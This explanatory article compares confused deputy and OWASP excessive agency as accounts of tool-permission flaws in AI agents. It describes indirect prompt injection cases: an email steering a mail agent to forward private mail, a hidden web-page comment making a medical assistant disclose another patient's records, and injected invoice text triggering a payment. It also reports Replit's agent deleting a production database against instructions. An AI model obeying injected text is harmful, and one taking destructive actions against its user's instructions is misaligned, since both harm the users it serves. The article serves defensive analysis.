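# Confused deputy and excessive agency as accounts of tool-permission flaws in AI agents

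## What is being reported when an AI agent misuses a tool?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools. These tools let it act on other systems, for example by reading a mailbox, changing a customer record or issuing a refund. If an attacker can get text in front of the agent, that text may steer it into using a tool against the person it works for. Whoever reports the incident then has to say what was at fault, which could be the text that got through, the permission the agent held, or the lack of a check before the action.

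The case for blaming the permission draws on two ideas. The older one, the confused deputy, comes from operating-system security and describes a program induced to use its authority for someone who lacks it. The newer one, excessive agency, is a category from OWASP, a non-profit community known for its lists of software security risks. It covers harm made possible by too much functionality, permission or autonomy. Neither idea settles whether a company should treat an agent's ability to do too much as a product defect. Researchers have reported agents that attackers could turn against their users, and some companies have replied that the agents were behaving as intended.

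### Agents, tools and permissions

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute NIST, defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus the "scaffolding" software that equips the model with tools. A tool is a function the agent can call to act on another system. Some companies call tools plugins or skills, and OWASP calls them extensions.

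*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps of a tool call. The scaffolding shows the model a description of each tool. The model produces a structured request that names a tool and fills in its values, such as an address and a message body. The scaffolding executes the request and returns the result to the model, and that result can influence the next step.

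*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) divides a mail agent into the language model, the framework that turns the model's output into tool calls, and the mail service that stores the messages and carries out the operations. The model therefore never accesses the mailbox directly. Different organisations may supply the three parts, which matters when somebody has to repair a fault.

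A credential is data that the agent's software presents to a service to establish on whose behalf it is calling. It is often a token that the service issued when the user signed in. A permission is an action that a system allows for the agent or for the credential it uses. One token may allow only reading, while another also allows sending and deleting. Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorization, which determines whether policy allows a particular request. An agent can hold a valid token and still lack the user's authority for the request it is making. An excess permission is one that the agent holds but does not need for its task.

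Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when it arrives in content that the agent reads as it works, such as a web page or an email. Conventional software can keep its instructions separate from the data it processes, but a language model takes in both as text. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI company Perplexity, lists the separation of code from data among the assumptions that agents change. In the set-up that Wu and colleagues studied, an attacker targeting a mail agent needs only to know the victim's address and send an email, without access to the victim's device, password, mail server or agent.

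### The mail agent

In a scenario from OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, a user gives a personal assistant access to a mailbox so that it can summarise incoming mail. The task requires only reading, but the developer has chosen a mail tool that can also send. An attacker's email then causes the agent to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. Suppose the tool can also delete messages. OWASP says a summarising tool should include neither sending nor deleting.

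The agent calls the tool's read function, and the mail service accepts the token and returns the new messages, including the attacker's. The model treats part of the attacker's message as an instruction, so it requests a search and then requests that the tool send the results to an outside address. The framework passes both requests on. The mail service sends the mail because the request is well formed and the token is valid for the user's own account, so all of this happens without anyone stealing a password or breaking into a server.

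The scenario already appears in OWASP's *LLM08*, the corresponding entry in an edition before the 2025 list. OWASP has since replaced the 2025 list. The 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first and excessive agency third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

Wu and colleagues reproduced this scenario in real mail applications. Using their own accounts and invented messages, they tried to make 63 applications retrieve private content and expose it. They paired each application with six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and succeeded in all 378 pairings, after 1.84 attempts on average. They stopped at the first success in each pairing, which gives 378 successes in 696 attempts, or about 54%. None of the applications reliably prevented the exposure.

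### Three candidate flaws

The agent forwarded private mail because the model followed instructions in a message, the agent could send mail, and nothing checked the recipient. The forwarding required all three conditions, so asking what caused it does not identify the flaw.

**The model obeyed text in a message.** The company that trained the model could make it more resistant to injected instructions, and the company that built the agent could add filters or firmer instructions around the model. NIST lists robustness to prompt injection as a model-level control and prompt engineering as a control on the agent system. It is doubtful that these measures can fully fix the problem. In controlled trials by Wu and colleagues, familiar injection techniques succeeded between 4.58% and 8.13% of the time, which suggests that training and system instructions had blocked most of these attacks. A new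 technique written for mail agents succeeded in 353 of 480 trials, or 73.54%. Four general-purpose defences that worked on the prompt or the incoming text left the rate above 71%. The researchers designed the technique themselves and did not test defences that require retraining the model, so the results do not show how much a model developer could achieve. They do show that an agent can resist known attacks and still be highly vulnerable to a new one.

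**The agent could send mail at all.** The repair is to remove that ability, either by substituting a mail tool that has no send function or by connecting the existing tool with a read-only token, so that the mail service refuses any request to send. OWASP recommends both for this scenario and treats excess functions and excess permissions as separate root causes. The tool's developer could offer a read-only version, and whoever connected the tool could choose that version or request a narrower token. If the product always requires full access to the mailbox, however, only the company that makes it can narrow that access. The Android Developers guide *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* likewise attributes the vulnerability to overly broad permissions, which allow an attacker to trick the model into harmful actions.

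There is some direct evidence that an agent's permissions limit the damage an attack can do. Wu and colleagues examined the 127 controlled trials in which their attack failed, and in seven of them the agent lacked the tool or permission the attack needed. That count is small, and it depends on how much access the test agents had as well as on how well the restrictions worked.

**Nothing checked the recipient.** The agent's framework, the mail tool or the mail service could run this check, or a person could approve each message before it goes. The mail service can't easily do it alone, because it can verify that the token permits sending but ordinarily has no record that the user asked only for a summary. The software between the model and the service can have both pieces of information, so the company that builds the agent, or the organisation that deploys it, is the likelier party to add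 the check. A prototype by Wu and colleagues puts the check there, comparing the proposed tool, recipient and scope with what the user's task allows before a sensitive operation goes ahead. OWASP also advises against relying on the model to decide whether an action is permissible.

The repairs differ in what else they would prevent. A model that never followed instructions in an email could still send private mail to the wrong person by mistake, and OWASP lists ordinary model error alongside prompt injection as a trigger of excessive agency. Removing the ability to send mail would prevent disclosure by email from either cause. It would not stop a malicious email from corrupting the summary itself, and deceptive output is one of the four kinds of harm that Wu and colleagues describe. A recipient check would catch the forwarded mail but not an instruction to delete the inbox.

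Changing the task can also change the diagnosis. Suppose the user had asked the agent to summarise the inbox and answer routine messages. The agent would then need permission to send, so that permission would no longer be excessive, yet the same malicious email could produce the same theft. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of multi-agent security, lists two relevant threats. The first is that injected content directs an agent's legitimate authority towards the attacker's goal, and the second is that it causes the agent to acquire or use permissions beyond those its task requires. The agent asked only to summarise fits both descriptions, while the agent also asked to answer messages fits only the first. Attributing the theft to excess permission therefore depends on how the task was stated, and the user may have given only a single vague sentence.

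### Why the choice matters

Four terms describe where a report goes and what may come of it:

- The vendor is the company that makes the agent product and receives the report.
- The integrator is the organisation that connects an agent to its own tools and data and sets the permissions.
- A security advisory is a published notice that describes a vulnerability, the software it affects and any available fix.
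- A bug bounty is a programme through which a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws of the kinds it has agreed to accept.

The same company may be both vendor and integrator, as when it sells a mail assistant with the tools already connected. When they are separate, the diagnosis decides who gets the report, and a report sent to the wrong party may reach someone who can't fix the flaw. A complaint that the model obeyed an email goes to the vendor, who may pass it to the model's developer. A complaint that the agent could send mail belongs with the integrator if the integrator picked the tool and the token. The vendor can then fairly answer that the product did what its customer configured it to do, unless the product offered no narrower setting.

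Wu and colleagues notified four makers of agent frameworks and 63 makers of mail applications about one attack technique. All four framework vendors and 18 of the application vendors acknowledged the risk. The disclosures led to 16 CVE IDs, the public reference numbers for recorded vulnerabilities, but vendors had not yet fixed the corresponding flaws when the paper appeared.

The diagnosis also determines what counts as a fix. If the flaw is that the agent obeyed the message, the vendor can block that message, show that the demonstration no longer works and close the case, although a differently written email might succeed the next day. If the flaw is the permission to send, the fix is to remove it, and anyone with access to the configuration can confirm the removal without running an attack. If the flaw is the missing check, the fix works if the system refuses to send to an outsider the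 user never named, whatever the model requests. A vendor may also decide that nothing needs fixing. *Takedown* (2025), a study of attacks on coding agents, describes vendors that classed some of the reported problems as intended behaviour, largely because the attacks began with a user action, such as searching the web or copying a code repository.

The mail agent's single failure could yield one entry for the whole chain or a separate entry for each defect, depending on the vulnerability database's rules. The categories often overlap in existing advisories. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) labelled a random sample of 100 GitHub advisories with the categories of OWASP's 2025 list. Twenty fell under excessive agency and 18 under prompt injection, with ten under both. In one advisory, an attacker's text influenced the values that a model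 passed to a tool, the software failed to constrain the model's output, and the tool forwarded the values to a component that executed them. Shifat and colleagues identified prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency in that sequence, which GitHub had published as one advisory.

Separating the trigger from the defect is one way to avoid counting the same event several times. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) does this by defining its subject as a software vulnerability triggered by a language model's action. Under that definition, the model's obedience is the trigger, and the entry records the flaw in the surrounding software. This works well when the software contains an evident mistake, such as running a command it should have rejected. It is harder to apply to the mail agent, whose send function worked exactly as intended.

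The format of advisories also limits what can be reported. GitHub's advisories, as Shifat and colleagues describe them, record the affected package, the range of affected versions, the severity and the type of coding weakness, but have no field for the model's part in the attack. If an integrator connects a sound mail tool using a token that grants too much access, there is an excess permission but no defective package or version to list in an advisory.

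## What is a confused deputy, and is an AI agent one?

The mail agent did its damage through a send function that had no bug. Security researchers have had a name for failures like this since 1988, when Norm Hardy published *The Confused Deputy*, a three-page account of how correct code destroyed a company's billing records. The events took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story nearly true, with inessential details changed.

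### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare kept a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file in SYSX called STAT. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own directory.

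SYSX also contained BILL, the file of billing information. A user learned the file's name and gave that name to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open BILL for writing because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

Hardy considers several checks the compiler might have made and rejects each one. Refusing file names in other directories would have blocked users who had good reasons to send output there. The programmers could not have written a check for names in SYSX, because that directory name did not exist yet, and someone with proper access might want output there. A rule against BILL alone would have left other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have had to extend the rule whenever Tymshare added a file. In Hardy's view, the code was correct when written and became wrong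 when Tymshare added the licence.

He attributes the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence. It should have used the licence to write the statistics and the user's authority to write the debugging output. But it had no way to specify which authority to use for each request, so the operating system allowed any request that either one covered.

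This arrangement is now called ambient authority. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!*, an article from a web security project, explains that the program making a request does not specify which authority to use, and the surrounding system automatically adds all the authority that might be relevant.

Tymshare first tried to fix the problem by adding a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. The compiler could then ask to open BILL on the user's authority alone, and the request would fail. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and the system had other kinds of authority besides access to files. The rules for opening a file had already grown so complicated that they needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s the last time Hardy wrote them down.

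### Capabilities

Hardy's preferred remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. A file name only identifies a file, so the operating system has to decide separately whether the program may write to it.

Under Hardy's scheme, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file and use it only to write statistics. A user who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability for the output file. A user who wasn't allowed to write to BILL would have no such capability to pass, so typing the file's name would have no effect. The compiler would not need to inspect file names or know what else was in SYSX.

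Hardy reports that systems built this way were usually smaller than equivalent systems based on access lists and performed excellently. He was senior architect at Key Logic, which had built a capability system called KeyKOS, so these are a developer's claims about his own product. He also warns that some systems added capabilities to older mechanisms and ended up with the disadvantages of both.

### Would least privilege have saved the file?

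Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the permissions its work requires. Tymshare's licence broke this principle, since the compiler needed to write to only one file in SYSX but could write to others. If Tymshare had given the compiler a licence for STAT alone, the operating system would have refused to open BILL, and the company would have kept its billing records.

Even with the narrower licence, a user could have named STAT as the file for debugging output. The licence would have let the compiler open STAT, and the output would have overwritten the statistics. The compiler would have been a confused deputy despite having no excess permission. Hardy makes this point in passing when he notes that STAT also needs protection.

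An access list, which is a list of who may use a resource and is attached to that resource, gives the same result. Tymshare could have left the compiler off the list for BILL, but it had to put the compiler on the list for STAT, and nothing on that list would show whether the compiler was writing for the company or for the user.

Some specialists go further and treat the two problems as unrelated. In *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, a mailing-list thread that Mark Miller opened in 2026, Alan Karp objected to an AI-generated answer that recommended least privilege as a remedy for confused deputies. He wrote that least privilege solves other problems and has nothing to do with this one, and that many people he works with on agent safety make the same mistake. Another participant, Matt Rice, asked whether a confused system has any more authority than the same system without the confusion.

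*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller et al., 2003) supports the distinction. It sets out seven properties that a system may have, and finds that preventing confused deputies and achieving least privilege depend on different ones. The essential property for preventing confused deputies is the absence of ambient authority.

Karp is right about the mechanism, but his statement is too strong if it is about harm. With a narrower licence, Tymshare would have lost some usage statistics instead of its billing records, and most companies would consider that a large improvement. The confusion between two authorities made a loss possible, and the excess permission made it bigger. If a report named only the excess permission, the resulting repair would leave the statistics file, STAT, exposed.

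### Access lists and request forgery

Hardy left it as an exercise for the reader to show that access control lists (ACLs) do not solve the problem. Tyler Close took up the exercise in *ACLs Don't* (2009), an HP Laboratories paper. He argues that ACLs cannot make correct access decisions once an interaction involves more than two parties, because the information needed for the decision is lost as one party passes a message to the next. According to the paper's web page, Close submitted it to a security conference, which rejected it.

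Close (2009) gave a worked example that June on a mailing list for web standards. A photo site and a printing site keep their files with the same storage service. When the photo site asks for a print, the printing site is supposed to create an empty file, give the photo site permission to write to it, and reply with its address. The photo site then asks the storage service to copy the photo to that address. A malicious printing site can instead reply with the address of another of the photo site's pictures. The storage service checks only that the request comes from the photo site, which has permission to write to its own pictures, so it overwrites that picture with the photo.

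Ian Hickson replied on the list that the photo site had trusted hostile input. Close asked what check it should have made. Hickson's objection has some force, because the photo site could keep a record of its own pictures and refuse any reply that named one. But every site would then have to anticipate which addresses might be dangerous, and Hardy thought it unreasonable to expect that of the compiler. Close proposed instead that a picture's address contain a secret nobody could guess, so that knowing the address would amount to having permission. A printing site that did not know the address could not send it. People now disagree about AI agents in the same way, with some blaming the malicious text and others blaming the authority the agent had when it followed that text.

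Close also cites cross-site request forgery, a common web attack that works in much the same way. A user logs in to a bank, which gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the session. The user then visits an attacker's page, which makes the browser send the bank a request to transfer money. The browser attaches the cookie automatically, so the request appears to come from the bank's customer. In a reading list on the subject, Miller credits Kragen Sitaker with one of the earliest diagnoses of confused deputies on the web, in August 2000.

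In cross-site request forgery, the browser is the deputy, but the usual account places the vulnerability in the website. *New Cross-Site Request Forgery Attacks*, a post on Bruce Schneier's blog, quotes a definition under which the flaw occurs when a site lets a logged-in user perform a sensitive action without verifying that the user invoked it. The site verifies only that the request came from the user's browser. *Defeating Cross-Site Request Forgery Attacks with Browser-Enforced Authenticity Protection* instead proposes a defence in the browser, which it says websites treat as the user's deputy.

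The most popular defence, according to Waterken, is for the website to put an unguessable secret in its own forms and reject any request that lacks it. An attacker's page doesn't have the secret, so it can't construct an acceptable request. Waterken describes this as a move from ambient to explicit authority, because the request must now carry proof that it is permitted.

As a precedent for agents, request forgery supports reporting the missing check rather than the permission as the flaw. The customer needs to be able to transfer money, and neither the form secret nor the browser defence removes that ability. The repair is harder to apply to agents. A form secret works because the attacker's page cannot read it, but an agent that reads an attacker's email also prepares the tool call, and its software attaches the same credential whether the user or the email prompted the call.

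### Two formal definitions

Researchers have since written definitions precise enough to test against particular agents. Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, represents a privilege as a pair (o, r), meaning permission to perform operation o on resource r. Priv(U) is the set of privileges that a user U has, and Priv(D) is the set that a deputy D has. A confused deputy occurs when four conditions hold:

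1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U), so the user lacks the privilege.
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D), so the deputy has it.
3. U sends a request to D.
4. As a consequence of the request, D performs o on r.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a narrower definition for agents. It requires an authenticated user who lacks permission to access a resource and an agent that has that permission. In their example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does because it also performs administrative tasks. If the agent runs the query, the employee has used the agent's higher rights. Gallo's four conditions also cover this case.

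The two definitions give different results for the mail agent. Its token was valid for the user's own account, so the agent had no rights that the user lacked. Under Siu and colleagues' definition, it is not a confused deputy, because the authenticated user is entitled to send mail from that account. They would classify the theft as indirect prompt injection, which under their definition requires that the instruction came from an unauthenticated source and that the resulting action did not serve the user's task. They include the second condition so that an agent can follow a recipe from a website without every instruction counting as an attack. Neither condition depends on how much the agent was permitted to do.

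Gallo's definition gives a different answer if U is the attacker. The attacker has no right to send the victim's mail, but the agent does, and it sends the mail because the attacker's email acts as the request. Surapani and colleagues also accept this wider reading, calling prompt injection a variant of the confused deputy in which untrusted content borrows a human user's authority.

The distinction affects which repairs work. A common recommendation is to run an agent with the rights of the person using it and no higher ones. This would stop the employee from obtaining the salaries, because the personnel database would reject the query, but it would not fix the mail agent, which already ran with its user's rights.

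Gallo adds a second test that comes closer to the idea of excess permission. A user selects some of their privileges when starting a task, and Gallo calls this selection C₀. Under this test, a deputy is confused if it acts on a target named in a request and the requester was not entitled to cause that action. Being entitled to cause an action is different from being able to perform it directly. For example, a payment service can move a customer's money because the customer was entitled to cause the payment, even though the customer has no direct access to the banking system. The test does not cover the compiler's own statistics, because the compiler writes them on its own behalf rather than at the user's request.

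If the user asks the mail agent only to summarise, C₀ does not include sending, so forwarding the mail is invalid even though the user could have forwarded it themselves. If the user also asks the agent to answer messages, C₀ includes some right to send, and Gallo's rule allows the theft unless that right is limited to particular recipients or messages.

Gallo also proves a limit on any check based only on privilege. Let A be the rule that allows or refuses an operation o on a resource r, and let ℓ be the request's lineage, meaning the chain of steps that led to it. If A ignores lineage, then A(o, r, ℓ) = A(o, r, ℓ′) for any two lineages. Suppose a mailbox's owner asks the agent to forward a message to an accountant, and on another day a malicious email causes the agent to forward the same message to the same address. The operation and the resource are identical, so a mail service that checks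 only the token must allow both requests or refuse both. Any rule that separates them has to use some information about where the request came from, and Gallo counts one-time codes and similar additions as ways of restoring some of that information. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is an exact formal version of Close's complaint about access lists.

His proposed solution is a mathematical model in which every step must show that it continues the previous one, and no step may add privileges. He leaves open how a real system would produce evidence of that continuity. He also acknowledges that an attacker might lead a program to treat a requested action as one it initiated, which would start a new lineage with the program's full privileges. This is a serious gap for AI agents, because injected text works by obscuring whose instruction the model is following.

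### How an agent differs from the compiler

Surapani and colleagues identify three differences between agents and the operating-system case. One is that an agent's decisions depend on its prompt and on chance. Hardy's compiler would have overwritten BILL every time a user named it, whereas the same malicious email may fail against an agent once and succeed the next time. A vendor's failure to reproduce an attack on the first try therefore doesn't show that the report is wrong.

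Authority is also spread across more parties. Tymshare's operating system handled both the user's authority and the compiler's licence, so one company could change how programs chose between them. With an agent, authority may pass from a user to an operator, then through the agent's software and its sub-agents to an outside service. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user authorises an agent to summarise invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the request, but not the restriction to reading, to a second agent that handles finance. The finance agent calls a payment tool with a valid credential, and the tool makes the payment. The payment service can confirm which software called it, but not that the request began in an email.

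The remaining difference is how the attacker's request arrives. The Tymshare user typed a file name in the place meant for one, so the compiler received it as the user's choice of output file. The attacker in the invoice example never calls the agent. The request is inside a document the agent was supposed to read, and nothing in the software marks it as coming from a different person.

That makes Hardy's remedy less complete for agents than it was for the compiler. Surapani and colleagues argue that strict use of capabilities would prevent untrusted content from borrowing unrelated authority. For example, an agent given only a capability to read the inbox could not make payments. But they also note that a capability for an entire email service would still grant too much, and that none of the frameworks they reviewed uses capabilities strictly all the way from the user to the tool. An agent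 asked to answer mail would need a capability to send it, and the model would decide when to use that capability. An attacker would only have to influence that decision, without supplying a capability.

### Which component is the deputy?

In Hardy's story, one program held the licence, took the file name from the user and asked the operating system to open the file, so that program was clearly the deputy. An agent splits these jobs between the model, which chooses the action, and the software that holds the credential and carries out the action.

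Siu and colleagues treat the agent as the deputy. The security company Quarkslab instead treats the tool as the deputy and describes the model as the "brain" that decides whether to call it. In Quarkslab's view, the underlying flaw is a tool that accepts the model's requests without checking them, and prompt injection is only a means of attack. In the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, "confused deputy" refers more narrowly to a fault in certain servers that connect agents to other services.

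Quarkslab built a deliberately vulnerable medical assistant with a tool that retrieved a patient's history by identification number. A tester logged in as patient 1, asked for another patient's history, and received it. Quarkslab then added an instruction telling the model to retrieve records only for the logged-in patient, and the same request failed. But when the tester gave the assistant a web page with a hidden comment containing a request for patient 2's records, the assistant disclosed them.

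Quarkslab finally changed the tool so that it checked the requested patient number against the identity of the logged-in patient. The hidden comment no longer worked, even after Quarkslab restored the original, weaker instructions. The demonstration used a small model from early 2024, so it is poor evidence of how easily current models follow hidden text, but the fix does not depend on the model. Quarkslab also offers a simpler fix in which the tool takes no patient number and always returns the records of whoever is logged in.

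The first successful attack used a plain typed request and the second used a web page. In both, as in the example of the employee and the salaries, the person at the keyboard wanted records that only the assistant could access. So how an instruction arrives does not determine whose authority an attacker borrows.

In the 2026 thread, Karp says checks of this kind can be difficult because in many situations it would violate policy or even the law for the deputy to know the requester's permissions. He gives the US health privacy law HIPAA as an example. Quarkslab avoided this problem because its rule was that patients may see only their own records. A tool for hospital staff would need to know which patients' records each employee was currently allowed to see, or ask another service to decide.

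Quarkslab's account fits its own example well, since the tool could reach every patient's records and the model could reach them only through the tool. It fits the mail agent less well, because a mail tool with the same check would find that the mailbox belonged to the person logged in and send the stolen messages. Refusing to send them requires information about the user's task, which the agent's software has, so here it makes more sense to treat the whole agent as the deputy, including the model that chose the action and the software that supplied the credential.

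## What does OWASP mean by excessive agency?

OWASP defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that enables damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output from a model, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The cause may be an injected email, an honest user's badly worded request or a model that performs poorly. The category is about how much the agent was able to do, unlike the confused deputy, which is about whose authority a program used.

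OWASP traces the vulnerability to excessive functionality, excessive permissions or excessive autonomy, and any one of them is enough.

### The three root causes

Functionality refers to the functions in the agent's tools. The mail tool in OWASP's scenario has a send function that a summarising assistant doesn't need, so the fix is a tool that can only read mail. In OWASP's other examples, a developer who wants an agent to read documents chooses a ready-made tool that can also change and delete them, or tries out a tool during development and leaves it connected after switching to a better one. OWASP also warns against open-ended tools, such as one that runs any command on the computer. If an agent only has to write a file, much less can go wrong with a tool that does nothing else.

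A tool's permissions are the actions that other systems allow it to take. For the mail agent, OWASP recommends connecting through OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant software limited access to an account, and requesting read-only access. Either this or the smaller tool would stop the agent from sending mail. But if the developer only replaces the tool, its access token still permits sending, so any other software that obtains the token can send mail. With a read-only token, the mail service refuses to send mail even if the tool has a send function.

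OWASP's two examples of excessive permissions describe different faults. In one, a tool meant to read from a database connects with an identity that can also add, change and delete records, which is more than the task requires. In the other, a tool meant to read the current user's documents connects through a privileged account that can open everyone's. Reading is the right operation here, but the tool does it with rights the user lacks. The employee who obtains salaries through an agent with higher rights is in the same position, so OWASP classifies a standard confused deputy as a case of excessive permissions. For such cases, it recommends carrying out each action in the context of the specific user, with the minimum privileges necessary.

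Autonomy is what the agent may do without anyone checking. OWASP's example is a tool that deletes a user's documents without confirmation. For the mail agent, the repair is to have the user review every draft and press "send". This keeps both the send function and the permission, so it is the only one of the three repairs that still works if the user has asked the agent to answer mail as well as summarise it.

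Excessive agency is broad enough to cover two of the mail agent's three candidate flaws, the permission to send and the missing check, which falls under the heading of autonomy. If a report cites only "excessive agency", the vendor can't tell from it whether to remove a permission or add a check.

OWASP lists logging and rate limits separately, as measures that reduce the damage but don't prevent it. With a cap on outgoing messages, the attacker might get only a few private emails before someone noticed, instead of the whole inbox.

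### An accident without an attacker

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his production database, which held live data, after he had told it to make no further changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and said the company would separate development databases from production ones.

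Nobody had attacked the agent, so a filter against injected text would have made no difference. Lemkin's instruction was only text in the model's input, so it could influence which commands the model produced but could not stop the software from carrying them out. In OWASP's terms, the agent had excessive permissions, because it could change live data during work that should have touched only a development copy, and excessive autonomy, because it could do something destructive without anyone's approval. The separation that Masad announced addresses the excessive permissions.

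The confused deputy account does little to explain this accident, because the agent was working for one person, the database was his, and no one else had asked for anything.

### From LLM08 to LLM03

OWASP first released its list for LLM applications in 2023, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Excessive agency was LLM08 in the 2023–24 edition and LLM06 in the 2025 edition, and it is LLM03 in the current one. OWASP (2026) dates the current edition 3 August 2026, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives 4 August. Eric's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (2026), published on a Taiwanese technology site, reports that both dates appear on OWASP's own pages and that the list's main page still presented the 2025 edition as the latest on 12 August.

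OWASP reassigns its risk numbers between editions, so a citation needs the year as well as the number. LLM06 meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition and now means unbounded consumption, the uncontrolled use of computing resources. LLM08 used to mean excessive agency, then weaknesses in the databases that models search, and now means the exposure of hidden instructions and other hidden context.

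The definition has barely changed in the 2026 version, which Infosecurity Magazine reports in almost the same words as its predecessor and with the same three causes. The new version adds a diagram of how the ten risks combine in an attack, which DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes as three concentric rings. The outer ring contains the ways into a system, including prompt injection, and the centre contains the final harms, such as the loss of confidential data. Excessive agency is in the middle ring with the risks that amplify an attack, because it can allow a successful injection to cause a dangerous action instead of just a wrong sentence. Eric points out that its box has a dashed outline, meaning it can also belong to another ring, for instance when an attack starts with a compromised tool.

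The diagram fits the mail agent well. The attacker got in through an email, and the agent's ability to send email turned a corrupted summary into a theft. This explains why the attack was so damaging, but a vendor could accept the explanation and still deny that it had built anything incorrectly.

### How OWASP made the 2026 ranking

Earlier editions of the OWASP LLM Top 10 relied on practitioners' votes. For 2026, OWASP also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told the security company ReversingLabs that automated classifiers found 6,639 records with enough detail to sort. The votes counted for 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). The project's leaders kept the incidents' share low so that one noisy year of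 data would not overturn the practitioners' judgment.

Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes the difference to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard to block injection that few successful attacks reach public databases. Misinformation showed the opposite pattern, ranking near the bottom in the vote and near the top on incidents.

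Excessive agency rose three places without such a conflict. Help Net Security reports that the vote and the data both indicated that damage is occurring in agent deployments. In a press release from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, calls excessive agency the risk on which expert judgment and the record agree most clearly. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) says the same in one passage, but in another says that sensitive information disclosure is the only entry on which the two fully agree. Either way, the incident record seems to have supported the practitioners' view of excessive agency.

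None of these accounts gives the number of incidents that fell under excessive agency. The closest figure is from Shifat and colleagues' much smaller sample of GitHub advisories, where a fifth fell under that category.

Third place is good evidence that people who build and defend these systems consider excessive agency a priority, but much weaker evidence of how risky any particular agent is. OWASP counted incidents, and nobody can turn that count into a probability of harm without knowing how many agents ran without an incident. A higher rank also does not prove that a risk has grown in absolute terms, because rank depends on how urgent the other risks are. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, says improper output handling fell to tenth because the risks above it became more urgent, not because it became safer.

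The choice of category also affects how many incidents count as excessive agency. According to Invicti, the 2026 entry on misinformation covers wrong answers that lead to wrong actions through a tool call. An accident like Replit's could go there, because the model made a mistake, or under excessive agency, because the agent had the power to act on it. Public vulnerability databases are likely to miss excess permissions that an integrator granted to software that has no flaw itself. The database of AI harms may record some of these cases, but probably only after something has gone wrong.

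The "defense effect" is plausible, but it weakens the incident data as a test of the vote. If many recorded attacks would confirm that prompt injection is a serious risk, and few are taken as evidence of successful defense against a serious risk, the data can hardly show that the voters were wrong.

### A separate list for agents

OWASP also has a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, numbered ASI01 to ASI10 and first published on 9 December 2025, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. The leaders of the LLM list say that it covers models as components of an application, while the agentic list covers the risks that arise when a model can act, with tools to call, memory that lasts between sessions and consequences in other systems.

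Excessive agency does not fit neatly into either OWASP's list for LLM applications or its list for agentic applications. A model that can't call any tools can do very little, so almost every case involves an agent of some kind. OWASP's 2026 entry for excessive agency refers readers to the agentic list for cases in which the model is an actor in its own right, and Invicti advises anyone deploying agents to use both lists.

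The agentic list separates tool misuse from identity and privilege abuse. Judging by the names, tool misuse means that an agent uses a permitted tool for a harmful purpose, while identity and privilege abuse means that it acts with an identity or rights it should not have had for that request. On this reading, the mail agent misused a tool, because it used a valid token for the user's own account, and the agent that disclosed the salaries abused privileges, because it used rights that the employee lacked.

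The distinction usefully separates two faults that OWASP's older category groups together under excessive permissions. It is less helpful for determining what was wrong with the mail agent's token, because forwarding the inbox would be tool misuse whether or not the user's task required permission to send email.

### Comparison with the confused deputy

OWASP connects the two ideas in its 2025 entry on excessive agency, where the reading list at the end includes an article on the confused deputy problem from the security blog Embrace The Red. The ideas overlap in many cases, but showing that a flaw exists requires different things for each.

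| | Confused deputy | Excessive agency |
|---|---|---|
| Does it need an attacker? | It needs another party who lacks the authority, though that party need not be malicious | No, a model's own mistake is enough |
| Does it need an excess permission? | No, a program can misuse a permission it needs | No, too much functionality or autonomy is enough |
| What is the defect? | The program uses its authority for the wrong party | The agent can do too much, or can do it without a check |

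The middle row matters most to a reporter who wants to blame the permission, because neither idea requires the permission to be excessive. Even with a licence that covered only the statistics file, Hardy's compiler could have overwritten that file. A mail agent that needs to send replies can still have excessive autonomy if it sends them without review. The reporter has to argue separately that the permission was excessive, whichever of the two terms is in the title.

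Showing that an agent is a confused deputy requires evidence of who made the request and what that party was entitled to do, while showing excessive functionality or permissions requires evidence of what the task needed. OWASP measures that need against the "intended operation" of the system. The developer knows what was intended, but an outside researcher may have to infer it from the product's description.

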